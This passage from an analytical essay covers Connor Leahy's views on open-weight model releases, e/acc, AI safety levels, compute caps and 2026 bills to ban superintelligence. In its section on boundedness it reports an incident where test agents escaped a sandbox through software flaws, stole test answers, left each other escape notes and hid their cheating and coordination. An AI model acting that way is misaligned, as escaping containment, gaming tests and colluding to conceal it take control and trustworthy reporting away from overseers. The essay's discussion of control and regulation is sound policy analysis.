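Leahy explained these releases in a 2021 post on the group's blog, as InfoQ (2021) reported when GPT-J came out. EleutherAI argued there that safety researchers needed large models of their own, because some abilities appear only in larger models and researchers must be able to examine a model's parameters to learn how it works. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were "not world-endingly dangerous". Researchers could therefore study them before more dangerous ones arrived.

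In the post, the group also argued that withholding a model would achieve little. It claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came from the paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could build such a model. It reasoned that if volunteers could build one with borrowed chips, a hostile government could too, and it expected the worst 1% of dangerous actors to cause over 99% of the harm. Leahy had made a similar point to VentureBeat in early 2021, when he called the spread of GPT-3-type models part of an "inevitable trend". The group also compared language models to Photoshop and wanted society to develop defences against fake text.

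The first argument has held up well. Black and colleagues listed studies that earlier public releases had made possible. In one of them, Kevin Meng and colleagues found where a model stores individual facts and edited them, so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Nobody could have done this through OpenAI's online service, which did not expose the parameters. But companies benefited as well as safety researchers. Microsoft used The Pile to train a much larger model of its own, and start-ups built products on EleutherAI's models.

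Whether the claim about the worst 1% holds depends on the kind of harm. It holds for propaganda, since a government can already pay for a troll farm, but it would fail for a model that let a few people do what once took a government.

### One rule applied to stronger models

Many people concluded that EleutherAI wanted to publish everything. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative in 2022 that this had "never been our stance", and that he strongly disagreed with groups that did want to. He compared language models to electricity, which people were right not to ban, and said that nuclear weapons were "a whole different class of thing" even though they use electricity. He expected someone eventually to build a truly dangerous AI system and hoped it would still be possible not to release it.

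He also thought people misjudged how much EleutherAI had sped up AI development. In the other 2022 interview, he said that researchers at the leading laboratories had understood the importance of GPT-3 at once and did not need volunteers to point it out. He also said the group had discovered two ways to make models more capable and kept them secret. One of these, prompting a model to reason step by step, became a standard technique. He conceded that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, though he didn't think it was.

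Leahy set out his later position in *The Compendium*, published with Alfour and three others in 2024, and in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, a Future of Life Institute interview about it that November. In the interview, he described how *The Compendium* groups those racing to build AGI by their motives, such as utopian hopes or a desire for power. The groups do not depend on whether members publish their models. He opposed the race itself and said that neither Anthropic nor any other private company should build AGI in the foreseeable future.

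In the part of that interview on open-source AI, he did not call for a ban on open weights. He thought a large company would probably reach AGI first, by enlarging its models and adding software that lets them act as agents. But he would not have been surprised if open-source developers did, because they try stranger ideas than companies with billions at stake. He also thought a group of hackers with a few consumer graphics cards and Llama 3, a model whose weights Meta had published, could already build AGI if they were very lucky. Two years later nobody has done so, but this is weak evidence against his claim, since he thought it would take a lot of luck.

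These texts do not show that Leahy reversed his position on releasing models. In the blog post where he defended publishing small models, he also said that EleutherAI would withhold a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. He had withheld his own copy of GPT-2 in 2019. Black and colleagues wrote that their case for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances". The models Leahy helped release look acceptable even by his 2024 standard. He doubted that anyone could turn GPT-3 into AGI by adding software, but thought it possible with a model as good as GPT-4.

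Leahy changed his view of the danger and of what people could do about it. In 2021, he treated small models as safe to study. By 2024, he thought that a better algorithm might produce AGI with no more computing power than GPT-3 had needed, and that each stronger open model made AGI easier to build. A published model could therefore become more dangerous as people learned to use it better.

He also gave up the idea that nobody could stop well-funded developers. EleutherAI had written that there was "very little one can do" about them, but in 2024 he wanted governments to stop them. This removes one of his main arguments for release, that publishing a model was harmless because someone else would have built it anyway. That argument no longer holds if governments can restrain the large companies.

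In 2022, Leahy and his co-authors criticised companies for using large language models while arguing that other people should not have them. His later position is not hypocritical, because he wants nobody to build AGI, including the companies.

### The case for open weights in 2026

Releasing open weights means publishing a trained model's parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. Tunguz (2026), an investor, tracks how open models have compared with closed ones on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Closed models were far ahead in 2023. Open models caught up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and kept pace for nearly a year, until a new generation of closed models pulled ahead. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that proposes a tiered approach to release, also finds that open models match closed ones within a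 few months.

The best open-weight models now come from China. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, 140 times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B. Leahy's example from 2021, a quadrillion parameters, is still more than 350 times larger, so it would not have ruled out any current model. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide. Leahy's underlying test, whether anyone can know what a model is capable of, is stricter but much harder to apply.

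EleutherAI has continued without Leahy. Stella Biderman, who became one of its leaders, told the US Senate in a written statement that keeping GPT-3 closed had held back research on its abilities, limitations and biases. EleutherAI now says that a handful of companies should not decide the future of AI, and that independent researchers must be able to study powerful models. It published its Pythia models with copies saved throughout their training, which let outsiders examine how a model learns as well as the finished model.

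Large companies now support open weights too. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, the companies concede that nobody can control weights after their release. They argue that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Nvidia has a financial interest in open models, since it sells the chips used to run them. The argument about defenders is also weaker than it looks, because a company can give trusted defenders access to a closed model without giving it to everyone.

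Ownership is harder to replace. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that users can own a model only if its weights are open, and otherwise depend on a company's rules and permission. The essay also accepts that open weights let criminals avoid those rules. Running the largest models yourself is expensive. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as 58 high-end consumer graphics cards have.

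Most safeguards are easy to remove from an open model because anyone can train it further. EleutherAI is trying to develop safeguards that survive further training. In 2025, EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that removing dangerous material from the training data left a model less able to give harmful information, with little loss of general ability. This helps prevent misuse, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. It does not address Leahy's main fear, a system that pursues its own goals.

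Like EleutherAI, Leahy dislikes a few companies deciding everyone's future. In the 2024 interview, he said that humanity should decide democratically whether to build AGI, and that the decision wasn't his. EleutherAI's response to concentrated power is to spread access to models, while Leahy's is to oppose building AGI at all. Spreading access works well as long as society can absorb the worst that any one user might do with a model, but it fails if a single copy could cause irreversible harm, because nobody can recall all the copies.

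Keeping weights secret may not be enough either. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, warns that guardrails would effectively disappear once AGI was widely available, whether its developers released it or someone stole it. And as long as open models trail closed ones by only months, withholding a particular model does little to delay the spread of its capabilities. Anyone who accepts Leahy's view of the danger therefore has more reason to limit the training of such models than to limit their publication.

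## The 2024 and 2025 interviews: compute limits and regulation

Limiting how companies train AI models is a job for governments, and much of Leahy's last two MLST interviews was about politics. In the April 2024 episode, recorded the day he debated Beff Jezos, he talked about populism and governance. In the March 2025 interview with Alfour, everything after the first hour was about democratic institutions, campaigning and international coordination.

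### The quarrel with e/acc

Jezos, whose real name is Guillaume Verdon, is a physicist, and e/acc began as an argument from physics. According to its founding texts, the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy. Life and civilisation are such arrangements, so on this view people should help civilisation grow as fast as it can.

Leahy starts from similar physics. In its notes to the 2024 episode, Machine Learning Street Talk describes his view of life as a process that "rides entropy". Entropy is a measure of disorder, and living things stay orderly by taking in energy and passing disorder on to their surroundings. But the episode also covered Hume's guillotine, the philosopher David Hume's point that facts about how the world is cannot by themselves establish how it ought to be. The notes list it alongside a distinction between three sides of morality: the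 epistemological (what is true), the decision-theoretic (which action best serves an aim) and the aesthetic (roughly, what one finds worth wanting).

This is a serious problem for e/acc's argument from physics. Even if the universe does favour growth, that is a fact of the first kind and does not show that growth is good; a tumour also captures energy well. Supporters of e/acc have a better argument that needs no physics. Technology has made most people richer and healthier, and fearful governments may hand control of it to a few officials and companies. Hume's guillotine does not apply to this argument. To answer it, Leahy has to show that AI differs from earlier technologies, which *The Compendium* tries to do.

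The notes also mention the need for "dynamic, competent, and incorruptible institutions" that can both handle risks and develop technology. Another chapter is about populism and the saying that the voice of the people is the voice of God, and the next is about how ideas spread by imitation. Leahy returned to the spread of ideas in 2026 on the Modern CTO Podcast, where he discussed how ideas can spread and do harm as diseases do. If they can, a majority may come to hold a harmful idea, which complicates his view that the public should decide about AGI.

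### Human and animal intelligence

Machine Learning Street Talk summed up the 2025 interview with the phrase "intelligence domination", meaning that a sufficiently advanced AI could subordinate humanity much as humans dominate less intelligent species. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide to do with forests. Leahy had put the point more carefully to *The Guardian* in October 2023. If people build systems that are better than humans at manipulation, business, politics and science, and do not control those systems, he said, "the future belongs to them, not us". The condition about control matters because greater ability alone does not make a system take over.

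About ten minutes into the interview, the conversation turned to ARC-AGI, a test by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, so by his measure a model can know a great deal and still not be very intelligent. For years the test results supported this view, because people found the puzzles easy and language models failed to solve them.

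By the time of the interview, it supported the view much less. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% on the first version of the test, though it used an enormous amount of computing power per puzzle. Chollet could still call this inefficient. Efficiency matters less to Leahy's argument, because a system with a dangerous ability still has that ability even if it needs a lot of computing power to reach it.

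A debate of nearly eight minutes on human and animal intelligence followed, with a reference to Max Bennett's book *A Brief History of Intelligence*. Bennett describes intelligence as a series of separate abilities that evolution added one by one, ending with language. This complicates the comparison with chimpanzees. A person raised alone in a forest would not dominate anything, because people dominate by using language to pool what billions of others have learned. Their power may therefore come more from culture than from the individual brain.

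If so, the analogy is weaker as a claim about raw intelligence, but this doesn't make AI seem safer, because language models learn from the written record of human culture and companies can run thousands of copies that share what they find. The analogy also leaves out advantages that people have over AI systems, at least at the start. People design and test these systems and own the buildings that house them, while chimpanzees had no such control over humans. The main question is whether people would keep these advantages.

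Leahy had discussed what greater intelligence could achieve in an earlier interview with the Future of Life Institute about AI progress, chimps, memes and markets. He argued that a market's efficiency depends on the observer, so an immensely intelligent alien could take as much money as it liked from a market that economists would say nobody can reliably beat. He added that people can also have an advantage without being clever. For example, an assistant who learns before anyone else that a chief executive has died can make money from the news. The assistant example is more convincing than the alien one because it shows how the advantage works. It also suggests a limit, since an AI system without private information or a trading account would lack the assistant's advantage.

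### Grown systems and three levels of safety

Leahy often says that engineers grow AI rather than design it. He said so to Clearer Thinking in 2023, and an MLST clip uses the claim as its title. Engineers write the training program and choose the network's size and data, but training sets its billions of parameters, and no engineer can tell from them what the finished model will do. By contrast, a programmer who finds a fault in ordinary software can usually trace it to a line of code and change that line.

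The comparison is fair, though "grown" can suggest that people understand nothing about the models. Researchers have found and edited single facts inside them, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Farmers also grew safe crops for thousands of years without understanding genetics, because they could see a bad harvest and plant again. Leahy doubts that people would get a second chance with superintelligence.

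The 2025 interview set out three levels of safety, which *Machine Learning Street Talk*'s chapter list gives as alignment, corrigibility and boundedness. An aligned system would be safe even if nobody could stop it. A corrigible system could have the wrong goals and still be safe, as long as it does not block its off button the way the coffee robot does. A bounded system could have bad goals and resist correction but still be safe, because its limits keep it from doing much harm.

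Each level depends less on the system's goals than the one before, and more on the people around it. Corrigibility works only if the person who can shut the system off notices the problem in time. Boundedness requires engineers to know a system's limits before they run it, and Conjecture tried to make that possible with cognitive emulation.

The speakers discussed all three levels in only about four minutes. In that time they brought up constitutional models and referred to the checks and balances that Montesquieu recommended for governments. Applied to AI, this would mean having several systems watch each other so that people need not trust any one of them. It works only if the systems do not cooperate against their overseers.

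An incident in the summer of 2026 tested both boundedness and mutual oversight. In an interview summarised in Ashby's *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (2026), Leahy described how OpenAI gave its agents a test inside a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from the internet. An agent used an unknown software flaw to break out, moved through the network to a machine with internet access, and used a second unknown flaw to steal answers from the AI company Hugging Face. Agents had also left each other notes about exploits and ways to escape. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that there were over a thousand agents and that they tried to hide their cheating and coordination.

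OpenAI had assumed a limit that did not hold. The agents did not need long-term ambitions to get past it, since they were only trying to finish an assignment. This is good evidence that containing a capable system is no substitute for knowing what it can do. It does not show that boundedness is impossible, because engineers can repair flaws in a sandbox, and Leahy and Alfour wanted limits built into the AI system itself.

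### Regulating before harm

Eight minutes of the 2025 interview covered regulation and risk assessment. The usual objection to Leahy's position is that governments make better rules when they have seen what goes wrong. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes. Rules written in advance may forbid harmless things and miss dangerous ones, and people lose the benefits of the technology in the meantime.

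Leahy replied in 2021 that a sufficiently powerful system could do irreversible harm on the first try. This explains why aviation is the wrong model for superintelligence, but the same reasoning would justify banning anything for which someone can imagine a catastrophe. The reply is persuasive only if the catastrophe is reasonably likely, so it depends on the arguments about goals and control.

There is also a debate over whether to regulate AI models or their uses (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Supporters of regulating uses say that it spares developers from burdensome licences. Supporters of regulating models reply that their approach puts the burden on a few developers and leaves users free. Leahy has to favour regulating models, since a system that escapes during testing does harm before anyone has put it to use.

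The Hugging Face attack makes it easier to meet the demand for evidence. Senator Bernie Sanders cited it when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence. But people recovered from the attack and learned from it, as they do after a plane crash, so it supports stricter testing rules at least as well as it supports a ban.

### From a six-month pause to licences

The pause letter of March 2023 covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but set no numerical threshold. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so other companies could not have known exactly where the limit was. The letter also called for oversight of large pools of computing power and for a government moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, but none of the leading laboratories paused.

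ControlAI published a much more detailed plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. Leahy did not co-write it, but ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, worked on both it and *The Compendium*. In the first of the plan's three phases, governments would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of their environment, and systems whose limits nobody knows. They would also keep AI below the human level at general tasks, using training compute as a rough measure of general ability. Developers would need licences to train large models, data centres would need licences to operate, and new uses of powerful models would need approval.

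In the second phase, a treaty would create an international commission to set the limits and a joint laboratory for research. People would develop more powerful AI only in the third phase, once they had a science that could measure and predict what it would do. The order matters to Leahy's case because *The Compendium* argues that nobody yet has such a science.

Regulators like training compute because they can calculate it before a run starts. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal article, explains that laws need a way to identify the most dangerous models and that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities nobody has observed before. Testing can find those abilities only once the model exists. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which surveyed 166 experts, found general agreement that several parties should set the thresholds and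 that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, but the experts were divided over the role of training compute.

### What a compute cap would stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives an example of a strict cap, though the figures are not Leahy's. It proposes an agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²².

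The rule of six operations per parameter per token shows which existing models would have fitted under that cap:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of a 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 470 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 32% |
| Llama 3, smallest version | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 72% |
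| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | about 4 × 10²⁴ (MIRI's estimate) | 400% |

Under MIRI's agreement, EleutherAI could have trained its largest model, though with monitoring, and OpenAI could have trained GPT-3. DeepSeek could not have trained R1, which was already far from the strongest by late 2026. MIRI accept that their cap is well below today's leading models, which they do not yet consider dangerous in the relevant sense. They set it low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need.

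A regulator could misapply the formula to DeepSeek-R1 by using its total parameter count. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so using the total would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about fifteen times too much.

A bigger problem is that the cap limits the compute developers use without determining how capable their models are. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model with little more than twice the compute of GPT-3, using a much smaller network and 50 times as much text. Both models fall under the cap, but the Llama model does far better on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

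### Better algorithms

This is the main objection to any fixed cap. Suppose that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance to a third every year, which is close to what researchers at Epoch AI estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. Then after t years, a developer who obeys the cap can match a model that would take this much compute today:

equivalent compute = cap × 3ᵗ

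For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, that is 9 × 10²⁴ after two years, more than DeepSeek-R1, and 8 × 10²⁵ after four.

Progress may now be much faster. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in a post titled *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss is the error base models make when they predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used these data the same month in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

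More computing power is unlikely to explain this. Under a simple power law, a company that had been quadrupling its training compute every year would have to increase it by 4⁷, or about 16,000 times, in a single year to make the error fall seven times faster in proportional terms. No company can get chips that quickly, so most of the acceleration probably comes from better methods or better data. OpenAI measured only its own models on its own code, and one cannot tell from a lower loss which abilities a model has gained. Still, at anything like this pace of progress, a cap fixed for 20 years looks hopeless.

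MIRI would let the parties change the thresholds as needed. To keep up with threefold annual progress in algorithms, they would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3, and to 1.2 × 10²² after four. One server with eight modern AI chips could do a training run of that last size in about six weeks. Lowering the cap can therefore offset better algorithms for a while, but the cap eventually covers equipment that a small business could own.

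In 2024 Leahy thought that a better algorithm might produce AGI with GPT-3's compute, and MIRI's cap would allow three times that much. If he is right, any cap that permits useful language models might also permit AGI. *A Narrow Path* partly addresses this by also banning AI systems that improve AI. In the interview with Patel, Paul Christiano argued that the laboratories should pause algorithmic progress itself until they could keep their weights and research secrets safe. He gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

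A compute cap would still slow developers down. It would forbid the large experiments in which they find and check many of their improvements, and stop them from combining the best new methods with the biggest data centres. It makes sense as a way to gain time, but it cannot work for decades on its own.

### Enforcement and power

Enforcement is hard even at the original figure. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips could finish it in a month, and MIRI put the cost at around a million dollars. Inspectors would have to find installations of that size in every country that has them. The supply chain would make this somewhat easier, since very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

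No agreement would work without China, and its government may well refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Christiano worried that China could steal a superintelligence while American laboratories were still building it, after which the laboratories could no longer risk slowing down. His proposal has the advantage that one country can start on it alone.

Leahy answers the race argument by denying that anyone can win the race. According to Ashby, he said in August 2026 that superintelligence is "not a weapon or tool - it's an adversary", and that it would destroy any nation that built it. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat on a ban.

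A government might cheat on a ban if it were only half convinced that it would lose control of a superintelligence. Suppose a country values controlling one at 1, losing control of it at −10, and doing without one at 0. Building it is then worthwhile only if the chance of control is above about 91%. But if the government expects a rival to build one anyway, and values that outcome at −5, building is worthwhile at any chance above about 45%. The figures are invented, but they show why a ban needs both inspections and persuasion. Inspections reassure each government that its rivals are not building, and persuasion lowers its confidence that it could control the result.

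Those who worry about concentration of power have a strong case against licences. Large companies can afford lawyers and audits, and newcomers often can't. MIRI's agreement would also let people keep using models trained before it took effect, including those far above the cap. The companies that own these models would keep their lead, and nobody could legally train a competitor. The joint laboratory proposed in *A Narrow Path* raises a similar problem, because it would be the only place in the world for the most advanced research.

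Leahy can reply that the race concentrates power even more, because the winner would have a superintelligence and voters would have no say. In July 2026 he told the journalist Robert Wright that the problem is "political not technical" and that private individuals at companies should not make such decisions. He is right that unregulated development does not spread power evenly. But an agency that tracked the world's chips would also be very powerful, and his incorruptible institutions would have to exist before anyone could safely give it that job.

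### From Conjecture to ControlAI

In March 2026 Leahy announced on his blog, in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, that the company was closing. Conjecture had earlier published a roadmap for 2025 and beyond, so it had expected to continue. No leading AI company has adopted cognitive emulation, and the closure does not settle whether the approach could have worked with more money and time.

Leahy moved to an organisation he already knew well. According to ControlAI's *Gabriel Alfour*, Alfour had helped Miotti found it. *The Compendium*, *A Narrow Path* and the campaign for a ban therefore come from one small group of people, so their agreement is not independent support for any of them.

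As ControlAI's US Director, Leahy leads its briefings for members of Congress from both parties. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence with no end date, unlike the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. In Britain, ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament as a private member's bill. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

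Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward the American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 23 September 2026. It would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so, a definition that covers AGI as well as superintelligence. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

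The bill's two bans are defined by what a system can do, so better algorithms would not make them outdated, as they would a compute cap. But nobody can be sure that a ban covers a system until someone has built it. The pause on advanced AI would help with this if the agency found a way to judge systems before developers trained them, and compute is still the easiest thing to measure at that stage.

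Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, including from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. But several AI company employees have endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".
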